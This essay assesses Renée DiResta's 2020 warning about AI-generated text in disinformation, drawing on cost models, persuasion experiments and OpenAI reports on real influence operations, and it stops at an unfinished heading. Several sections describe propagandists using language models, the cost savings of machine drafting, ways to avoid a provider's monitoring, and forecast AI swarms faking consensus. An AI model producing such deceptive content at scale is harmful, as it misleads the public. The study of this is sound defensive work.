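# Renée DiResta's 2020 warning that AI-generated text is the scariest deepfake

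## What DiResta argued in 2020

Renée DiResta published the essay "AI-Generated Text Is the Scariest Deepfake of All" in Wired in 2020. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI to pass for real, and most of the worry about deepfakes at the time was about video. DiResta argued that machine-written text that passes for a person's would do more damage to public debate, because an operator could spread it widely and slowly without anyone noticing.

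In 2020, DiResta was technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a center that studied the abuse of online platforms. She is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University. She studied influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions. She had analyzed Russian social media data for the US Senate, and much of her writing about AI in 2020 drew on what she had seen people do by hand.

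### Background

Before the 2020 US election, experts feared that fake videos would show candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (Axios, 2019) reported that fear and a new one about machine-written text. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, had built GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing prose, and was withholding the strongest version for fear of misuse. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, reached a limited group of testers in June 2020.

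Both are language models, systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user types an opening, called a prompt. The model predicts a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text until it has a tweet or an article. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. The model learns to predict from a very large body of writing, which for GPT-3 included Wikipedia and text collected from across the web. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

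Until then, propagandists had needed people to write their posts. The Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 election relied on hundreds of people, according to *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chinese authorities had been hiring commenters since 2004, and by 2016 they were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year. The best-known Russian "troll farm", the Internet Research Agency (IRA), paid staff to write posts in shifts under invented names.

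### The Wired essay

This account of the Wired essay relies on a published summary and two quotations, not the full essay. The summary, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, opens with a distinction between synthetic media, which AI generates entirely, and modified media, which someone makes by altering a real original.

DiResta explained why this matters in a podcast interview that September (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 81*). An investigator who finds the original of an edited video can show what changed, but a generated video has no original. Similarly, a search engine can find the source of an article that a troll copied, but an article written by a model exists nowhere else.

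DiResta argued that an operator would hold a fake video or recording for a chosen moment, such as the days before a vote, while text suits slow, continuous use on public forums. She wrote that text "could instead be used in bulk, to stitch a blanket of pervasive lies." In the interview, she said she expected text to escape notice because a scandalous video causes a short sensation that attracts journalists and researchers who want to know who made it, while a stream of ordinary comments does not. She also thought that propagandists had little need of AI video, since crude editing worked well for them. For example, someone had slowed down a speech by Nancy Pelosi so that she sounded drunk, and the clip went viral.

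So far this shows only that text would be harder to catch, not that it would be more harmful. A video that journalists expose within a day may already have done its harm, and a comment that nobody investigates may have no effect on anyone. DiResta also needed to explain how dull text changes minds. She pointed to the "majority illusion", in which readers who repeatedly see the same opinion, apparently from many different people, come to think that most people hold it.

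DiResta did not expect detection software to solve the problem. "The war between fakers and authenticators will continue in perpetuity," she wrote. The Montreal summary ends with a preference for media literacy over technical defenses that an arms race would make obsolete. That preference may partly be the institute's, because its staff mix their own views into its summaries.

### Two meanings of "majority illusion"

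The phrase "majority illusion" comes from network science, where it has a different meaning. In *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) asked how a rare behavior can look common to people who see only their own contacts. In their simplest example, three people in a network of 14 have some trait. If the three are at well-connected points, each of the other 11 sees the trait in at least half of their contacts, but if the three are elsewhere in the same network, nobody does.

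This happens because many people see what well-connected people do. A randomly chosen link is 50 times as likely to lead to a person with 50 contacts as to a person with one, so people overcount whatever the popular do. In simulated networks of 10,000 nodes with a few big hubs, 60 to 80 percent of nodes could see a majority of their neighbors active when only 5 percent of all nodes were. In a real network of political blogs, as many as 60 to 70 percent could see an active majority when 20 percent of blogs were active, provided the active blogs were the best connected.

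Everyone in that model is real, whereas DiResta was concerned about many fake voices creating a false majority, the impression that most people hold a view. She had described this two years earlier in The Yale Review's *Computational Propaganda*, where bots and invented personas produce "manufactured consensus" by pushing a topic into the trending list. In CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), she applied the term "majority illusion" to AI accounts that echo other people's posts in the replies. According to The Bulwark's *Influencers, Bullshitters, and How We Lost a Shared Reality*, her 2024 book uses the term for fanatics who post more than everyone else. These fanatics are real people, as in the network model, but they make their view seem common by posting often, while Lerman and colleagues' active nodes do so through their position in the network.

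The network result therefore supports DiResta's argument less than the shared name suggests. It shows that people misjudge majorities, but also that the misjudgment depends heavily on who is well connected, and new fake accounts are not. Even a thousand accounts without followers would not distort anyone's view of their own contacts, however much they posted. In a comment section, everyone who opens the page can see the same comments and the commenter needs no following, so comment sections are the first place to look for any false majorities created by bulk text.

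### The Atlantic essay

DiResta's companion piece, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, ran in The Atlantic on September 22, 2020, also under the title *In the Future, Propaganda Will Be Computer-Generated*. It opens with the case of Alice Donovan, a supposed freelance journalist who started pitching articles to CounterPunch, a left-leaning American site, in 2016. CounterPunch ran a handful over 18 months. Then a Washington Post reporter called the editor about an FBI report that identified Donovan as a persona invented by Russian military intelligence.

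The editors reviewed the articles and found plagiarism. Some of Donovan's work seemed to have been copied from Sophia Mangal of the Inside Syria Media Center, but Mangal was also invented, as were the colleagues the editors tried to trace. The center was a front whose staff had stolen photographs and copied articles, and some of them filed three or four stories a day. DiResta's team later found similar activity in data that Facebook had attributed to Russian military intelligence, including clusters of personas used to share the fake journalists' work.

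The agents' laziness gave the operation away. Writing takes time, so they copied other people's text and reused their own, and investigators could search for the copied text and the stolen faces. By September 2020, stolen faces were already giving way to AI-generated ones. PeaceData, a front site run by the IRA, used AI-generated portraits for its invented authors. It hired real American freelancers to write the articles without telling them whom they were working for, and some later gave interviews about it, a risk that using a language model would avoid. DiResta predicted that AI text would remove the remaining signs, such as repeated phrases and copied paragraphs, and that operators "far less sophisticated than the Russian government" would be able to generate fake tweets and op-eds.

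GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay from DiResta's prompts. She found that it rambled but produced "any number of unique takes" that a person could quickly polish and post. The process she described therefore included a human editor, which the word "infinite" in the title obscures.

In the last part of the essay, DiResta predicted that readers would trust both texts and the strangers who post them less. She saw this starting already. Twitter users were calling each other bots, and some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that software had generated his voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape (an early case of the liar's dividend, the gain from dismissing true evidence as fake). She thought that users and companies would stop judging the authenticity of each post and instead look at whether a real person was behind the account. She had reservations about this change because it would give more power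 to platforms that many Americans already thought too powerful, and would threaten an old tradition of anonymous speech that includes the Federalist Papers.

### Six claims

Taken together, the two essays make six claims that evidence can support or undermine:

1. AI text passes as human writing and removes the tells that investigators rely on.
2. It spreads the capability to weaker actors.
3. Bulk text creates false majorities.
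4. Text does more harm than video.
5. Trust falls.
6. People and platforms turn from judging content to verifying identity.

DiResta's claims about a false majority and her comparison with video come from the Wired essay, and the rest come mainly from The Atlantic. One claim could be wrong even if another is right. AI-generated text might fool every reader without changing their sense of what most people think, and it might do real harm but less than video does.

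### The distribution objection

Raterink (2021), who had worked alongside DiResta's team, raised the main objection within a year. In *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, Raterink argued that synthetic media had hardly mattered in the 2020 election. The one notable case was a persona with an AI-generated portrait in a campaign against Hunter Biden. Raterink suggested that a propagandist's money "might be better spent on talking heads than on talking bots," because well-known people with verified accounts had spread most of the misleading content.

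Some of Raterink's reasons are out of date. In 2021, the best models were hard to get, and their output needed careful tuning to stay on topic and escape detectors. Raterink also passed on the advice, still plausible then, that a question like "What is the day after Monday?" would expose a chatbot. The reason that still holds is the difficulty of distribution, or getting content in front of real people. An operator needs accounts, and platforms limit how fast anyone can create them, use tests to block automated sign-ups, and look for suspicious patterns in how posts spread. Better prose doesn't help an operator get past these barriers. The later essay *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* makes the objection more bluntly: "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

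DiResta's later work allows for this point. With Josh Goldstein and others, she wrote *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of a workshop that Raterink attended. It lists four things a propagandist must have: a capable model, access to it, the infrastructure to distribute its output, and an audience the message can influence. Language models meet the first requirement, and cheap or open ones meet the second.

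The report still focuses on text over video because researchers had studied text less, people find it especially hard to recognize as AI-made, and access was spreading fast. These reasons don't show that text does more harm. The report also connects writing to distribution, since a model produces new wording every time, which makes an operation harder to discover, and undiscovered accounts keep their audience.

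### What the writing costs

In the podcast interview, DiResta raised the question of how much a propagandist would save by having a language model do the writing, wondering whether one person feeding AI text to many accounts would replace the army of trolls. Musser (2023) tried to answer it with a simple cost model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. In this setup, a language model drafts short posts, and a person reviews each draft and approves, lightly edits or discards it. The cost depends on five quantities.

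| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | posts a person writes per hour by hand | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | how many times faster a person prompts for and reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| p | share of drafts good enough to use | 0 to 1 | left open |

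The wages and writing speeds come from press reports on the IRA and a related Russian outfit, Cyber Front Z, which wanted 200 comments per shift. The range for α comes from studies of programmers who used AI assistants, because nobody had done similar studies of propagandists.

A post written by hand costs w/L. A draft costs the reviewer's time, w/(αL), plus IC. Since only a share p of drafts is usable, the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post. Machine drafting is cheaper when

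(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

and the saving per post is the right side minus the left. Because running the model costs so little next to wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If reviewing is six times as fast as writing, the operator comes out ahead once a little more than one draft in six is usable.

This estimate uses the midpoints and assumes that three drafts in four are usable. Writing a post by hand costs $5.47/15, or about 36.5 cents. Reviewing a draft costs $5.47/90, or about 6.1 cents, and running the model adds a cent, for a total of 7.1 cents. Dividing by 0.75 gives 9.4 cents per usable post. The operator saves about 27 cents a post (74 percent), or $2.7 million over 10 million posts.

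Musser also drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. The average saving over 10 million posts was about $3 million, with a 95 percent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Machine drafting paid off on average once a quarter of the drafts were usable, so even a fairly unreliable model cuts the cost of writing.

These savings are small for a state, however. One press estimate put the IRA's entire 2014 budget at $10 million. The Russian operations that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021 produced about 5 million tweets, and the midpoint estimate of the saving on those is about $1.4 million. A small operator with 100,000 posts would save $27,000. The supply also remains limited while a person reads every draft. At the midpoint estimates, a reviewer reads 90 drafts an hour and keeps about 67, roughly four and a half times the 15 posts a person could write by hand. An operator would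 have to drop the reviewer to approach the infinite supply in DiResta's title. Musser estimated in 2023 that a fully automatic post would cost at most 2.4 cents, and thought this approach could already work for campaigns that aim only to distract, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

Musser's cost model gives firmer support to the claim about weaker actors. DiResta noted in The Atlantic that OpenAI was restricting access to GPT-3 and guessed that hostile countries would build copies. Musser's figures suggest that they would not need to. An operator could adapt a free model for about $600, so training one from scratch for $4.6 million would save money only beyond roughly 410 million posts. Free models also make it harder for a company to deter misuse by monitoring its customers. If the company's model produces usable drafts 75 percent of the time and a free one 70 percent, monitoring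 can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts before a propagandist switches to the free model.

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, so it leaves out what Raterink thought decisive. Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content. How much this omission matters depends on the share of an operation's budget spent on writing, which nobody has published. If that share is a fifth, the 74 percent saving in the example cuts the total cost by 15 percent; if it is four fifths, by 59 percent.

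The model also counts posts regardless of whether anyone believes them, and it leaves out the value of better writing. The latter omission understates DiResta's case, which rested at least as much on the loss of telltale signs as on lower costs. Musser credits her with the example that some Egyptian and Saudi networks were already posting Quran verses automatically, so a language model would save them little but make their output much better. Habit may matter too. Musser observes that propagandists were slow to adopt deepfake images and video, and that a department whose standing depends on its headcount has little reason to automate.

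Distribution may be getting cheaper too. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus points to Doublespeed, a venture-backed company that offers to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts" and runs them on physical devices so that the activity looks human. The company's advertising is poor evidence that its product gets past the platforms' defenses, but if it does, the bottleneck Raterink identified eases for anyone who can pay.

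## Experiments on deception and persuasion by AI text

Musser's cost model leaves out readers' reactions. Other researchers have measured these by showing people AI text and asking who wrote it, how credible it is, or whether they agree with it.

### Whether readers can tell

GPT-2 could already produce news articles that readers found credible. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, gave three sizes of the model the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had each one write an article. Readers found the smallest model's articles much less credible than the original. They rated the two larger models' articles as credible as the original, and in one case more credible. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* (2020), Kreps and McCain wrote that people could point to errors of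 grammar or fact in AI text and still conclude that it was authentic.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) describes a test by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognizing false tweets written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92).

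Later studies mostly agree that people have trouble telling AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German theses. They correctly identified 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. In another study, 600 crowd workers could not tell the two apart. Some of the samples are tiny, such as the eight spine-surgery faculty and fellows who judged application essays.

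Software is now much better than readers at detecting AI text, although the AI detectors in the lecturers' study also did only slightly better than chance. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the newest general-purpose models, asked in a simple prompt whether AI wrote a text, are about as good as the best specialized detectors. These models can often name the company whose model wrote a story, news article or op-ed, and sometimes the author of a human-written text.

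DiResta's first claim therefore holds for readers but looks weaker for investigators. An operator with a language model doesn't need the copied paragraphs that exposed Alice Donovan, but the model's text has a style that software can recognize. The operator could try to hide that style by editing the drafts, and a 20-word comment gives a detector far less text to analyze than an op-ed does. Detecting machine-written text also doesn't prove deception, because many honest people now use machines to write. If software can name a human author from one text, it also threatens the anonymous speech that DiResta wanted to protect.

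### Persuasion by a single text

Readers may find a text credible without changing their minds. In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues had GPT-2 imitate stories on immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Neither the human nor the machine versions changed readers' attitudes to immigration. CSET did find an effect when it tested GPT-3 on a less familiar subject, sanctions on China. Twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions after reading five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

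*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples, and had it write three articles. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main point. Their opinions on the other four topics, given without reading anything, served as the control.

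| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3 alone came within four points of the real propaganda, and with either kind of human help the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The figure for the "best" article is probably too high. That article was chosen because it persuaded the most respondents, which a propagandist could not know without running a survey, and the highest of three scores is usually due partly to luck.

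The topics may explain why these articles persuaded readers when the immigration stories did not. Few Americans have a settled view on medical supplies in Syria, and Goldstein and colleagues list readers' prior knowledge as a question for later research. They also measured agreement right after participants read the articles, and those participants had chosen to take a survey. People who come across the same article while scrolling might not read even the whole headline.

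*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with articles from a live operation. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, copied other outlets' stories until September 2023, when its operators began rewriting them with a language model. The researchers showed 880 US adults articles on the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main points, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the change, although more articles do not necessarily mean more readers.

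### Persuasion in conversation

A language model can answer a reader's objections, unlike an article. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. On a 100-point scale, conversation moved opinion 2.9 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41 percent more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52 percent more). These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

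Most of the persuasive effect came from facts, or from statements that sounded like facts. Models told to supply information were 27 percent more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. However, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The study also supports DiResta's claim about weaker actors. Adding a second program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies raised a small free model's effect from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o.

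*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring or interaction in two US studies. This roughly agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found about tailoring, but not with what they found about interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because, with nearly 77,000 participants, they were well placed to detect a difference of three points.

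The companion study in Nature dealt with candidates, on whom voters tend to have firmer views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in US, Canadian and Polish elections. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about six minutes of chat in the US trials moved support by nearly four points out of 100, more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment does not show how persuasive an AI could be if it hid that aim.

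The newest experiments come closer to that case, because participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with AI models or with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. Participants hardly noticed falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

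In the condition most like an online forum, the researchers limited the models to messages of about 50 words, sent at the debaters' own pace. With these limits, the models' lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared. A model that writes short comments at human speed is thus about as persuasive as an expert, but an operator can run many copies of it, while world-champion debaters are scarce.

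But by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people talk to a stranger for that long without pay. The researchers suggest that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, which is similar to Raterink's objection about distribution.

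### Simulated crowds

Faking a majority takes many voices, so it matters whether a model can imitate a whole discussion. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) took real Reddit threads and had two models write replacement comments under the same posts. Participants saw the real and simulated threads side by side, with the same length and structure, and were asked to pick the human one. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgments from 203 participants.

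Participants were right 61 percent of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66 percent) than against Llama 3, a free model from Meta (56 percent). Guessing alone would give 50 percent. If participants recognized the human thread in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 61 percent means they would have recognized it in 22 percent of cases and guessed correctly in half of the others. For Llama 3, they would have recognized it in only 12 percent of cases.

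Longer threads did not reliably help participants spot the fake. Those with the best scores most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, and many found the simulated comments too formal or polite. An operator could probably fix some of this, because the researchers used a basic prompt without individual personas, and both models date from 2024. The test was also easier than real life in that participants knew one of the two threads was fake, while someone reading comments under a news article has no warning and no real thread for comparison.

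The experiment shows that a simulated crowd can pass as real, but it did not measure whether the crowd changes anyone's idea of what most people think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that such a crowd would. They describe swarms of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision. In their account, a swarm would plant the same view in many separate communities and like its own posts, and people who saw this "synthetic consensus" would adjust their opinions to fit.

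The policy forum by Schroeder and colleagues in Science is a forecast, and they call its harms "conditional claims". Their main evidence about a past operation counts against the forecast. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers take this to show the limits of human labor, which AI could remove. But poor distribution could equally explain the result, and more text would not fix that. Their best answer is that AI agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and win followers there. If that worked, fake accounts would gain the connections that new ones lack.

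### Text against video

DiResta's claim that text does more harm than video is the hardest to test, and most experiments compare one text with one video. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular clips about COVID-19. For each message, 7,609 Americans either watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing.

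The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. For the advertisements, video raised belief that the events had really happened by 0.26 SD more than the transcript did, but it moved attitudes by only 0.08 SD more. The transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 SD compared with seeing nothing, so video roughly doubled a very small effect. The COVID-19 clips showed a similar pattern. A transcript is dull reading, so a well-written article might have narrowed the gap. But David Rand, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video might catch more people's attention in a real feed.

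Two studies compared deepfakes with text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a presidential candidate, and placed it in a simulated Facebook feed in a study with 5,724 respondents. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the fake deceived 42 percent of those who saw it as video, 44 percent who heard it as audio and 42 percent who read it. Fake text may even be harder to detect. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2024), with 2,215 participants, found that people were better at telling real speeches from fabricated ones when they had sound and pictures than when they had only text.

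Other experiments found that video does more damage than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake scandals about an innocent politician. The videos, whether made with AI or ordinary editing, hurt the politician's reputation and lowered people's intention to vote for them, but the text-only fakes did not. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports a study by Gillian Murphy and colleagues with 443 participants in Ireland. Six percent falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after an amateur audio or video deepfake and 25 percent after one made with a paid service. The effect on votes was inconsistent, with deepfakes hurting one of the two politicians but not the other.

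A single piece of text can be as deceptive as a single video, but none of these experiments found text more damaging, and some found it much less damaging. The 54 experts in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) also rated video deepfakes the most threatening kind of AI disinformation overall and text the least, although they ranked text first for health.

### One item against many

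DiResta's argument, however, was about the volume of text, which a comparison of single items cannot test. In the experiment with political advertisements, video moved attitudes by about 0.15 SD compared with seeing nothing, and the transcript moved them by 0.07 SD. If the effects of separate exposures simply added up, three transcripts would move attitudes more than one video.

The effects of separate comments probably do not simply add up. A second comment that makes the same point may have less effect than the first, and the first one's effect may have faded by then. The majority illusion works the other way, because it needs many comments to have any effect. If Dan is right that a single text fake does no damage, adding up the individual effects gives zero for any number of fakes, and DiResta's case depends entirely on the majority illusion. The sum also counts only the texts a person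 reads, which may be a tiny fraction of those an operator posts.

Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage from fake videos and sometimes removed it. DiResta expected text to escape such scrutiny, so an experiment without corrections may understate how harmful text is relative to video. In a fairer test, researchers would show one group a fake video followed by any fact-checks it attracted, and another group scattered, uncorrected comments over several weeks. They would then ask both groups what they believe and what they think most other people believe.

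## Influence operations found using AI text

Experiments measure how AI text affects people who read it, but an influence operation has to reach readers first. Most of the evidence on whether real operations reach readers comes from the companies whose products they misuse, and each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI can read an operator's prompts but has to search other companies' platforms to find out what happened to the resulting text. X can see which accounts act together, but not necessarily which program wrote their posts.

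### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), OpenAI had disrupted two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, which mainly used its models to write social media posts and comments. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one platform or community, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or violence.

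According to The Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024), the Iranian operation, IUVM, had accounts on three social networks with 10, 76 and 274 followers. The FBI had seized its domains, and platforms had repeatedly removed its accounts.

Goldstein and DiResta responded a week later in MIT Technology Review, urging companies to be open about such cases, according to CSET's *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024). OpenAI has since published many more cases. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese networks, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a self-described think tank that Russian accounts promoted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian front organization in Latin America and a group of fictitious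 journalists created in Iran.

| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reach reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Short comments and images | Little or no engagement with most posts; Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the institute's website | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel; low Category 3 |
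| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Improving articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to the comments |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Internal reports, and some forged documents and audio scripts | Claims that prompted fact-checks and official denials; Category 5 |

The Chinese networks came closest to what DiResta had predicted but reached the fewest people. The operators of the first probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Users in the second network requested short, colloquial comments in bulk, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI depends on new data centers and has an interest in blaming foreign agents for opposition to them,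 which makes its finding that the data center campaign had no meaningful reach more credible. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, called China's AI work "interesting but not effective" in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*.

The Iranian operators tried two methods at once, which allows a rough comparison. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they pitched articles on the US–Iran conflict under seven invented names, much as Russian intelligence had done with Alice Donovan. Getting an article published gave them access to the outlet's audience. One outlet that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though few of them may have seen the articles. The operators also generated batches of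 comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. Much of what the front organization published was original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. But the operators did use ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. AI text may therefore have contributed to the operation's reach through a few forgeries rather than a flood of comments.

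### How the operations gave themselves away

OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere online, although DiResta had expected language models to put an end to copied articles. Some of the 34 appeared under the wrong author's name. The site credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. An article on Germany called the traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed authors, who had not known that the site was using her name.

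AI-generated social media posts helped to expose this operation, because OpenAI's investigators followed them to the website. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but they wrote that instruction in Russian, and OpenAI could read it. Operators who run a free model themselves avoid this risk.

OpenAI's reports therefore leave out an important group, operators who run other models on their own machines. The company notes that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasizes running Chinese models this way, and OpenAI cannot see those prompts. A comment campaign that worked because nobody noticed it would not appear in any report either. The low scores show only that some attempts at bulk text failed.

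The reports also give little support to the claim that AI text empowers weaker actors. Most of the operations come from Russia, China or Iran, which ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed. *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse*, by Kohanets, also describes a February 2026 case in which OpenAI banned accounts tied to the Russian project Rybar. The private company behind the data center comments is the closest to a newcomer, but it had government clients. Small groups may be using free models undetected, but these disclosures cannot establish that.

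The operators also did not resemble the autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast. The data center network's operators were still asking ChatGPT for code to automate logins. Hackers have moved further toward autonomy. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes increasingly autonomous cyber operations, with software that automates each step of an attack.

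### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly, the fake American news site, comes closest to a natural experiment because its operators ran it first without a language model and then with one. Wack and colleagues collected its articles before anyone had publicly exposed the site, and analyzed 22,889 of them from April to November 2023. Until September 20, they could trace every story to a small set of other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, because the operators had copied the text. After that date, searches for the articles' wording found no matches on other sites.

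This is direct evidence for DiResta's claim that AI removes the signs investigators rely on, but the AI-generated text contained new ones. Some articles ended with notes that revealed the operators' instructions, such as favoring Republicans and being cynical about NATO. One article included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News, the source of the original story. The researchers could also still match many articles to their sources because the site reused the same pictures on the same day. The BBC and Clemson's Media Forensics Hub exposed the operation that December.

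The operators also used the model to score other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to help decide which ones to rewrite. The model could add the desired slant to a neutral story or translate a Russian one, so the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their politics. Coverage of crime and guns rose, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

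The comparison has weaknesses. The site's output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers measured the 2.4-fold increase against the busier period before that. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as staffing. They also had no figures on readership.

Most of the AI text was meant to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to one of its invented stories, not to persuade anyone. The site helped spread more than a dozen of these stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one claiming that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Soon after the site was exposed, several near-identical sites appeared under other names. Cheap text thus lets an operator who loses a site quickly fill another,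 a benefit that Musser's cost model leaves out.

### Storm-1516 and its influencers

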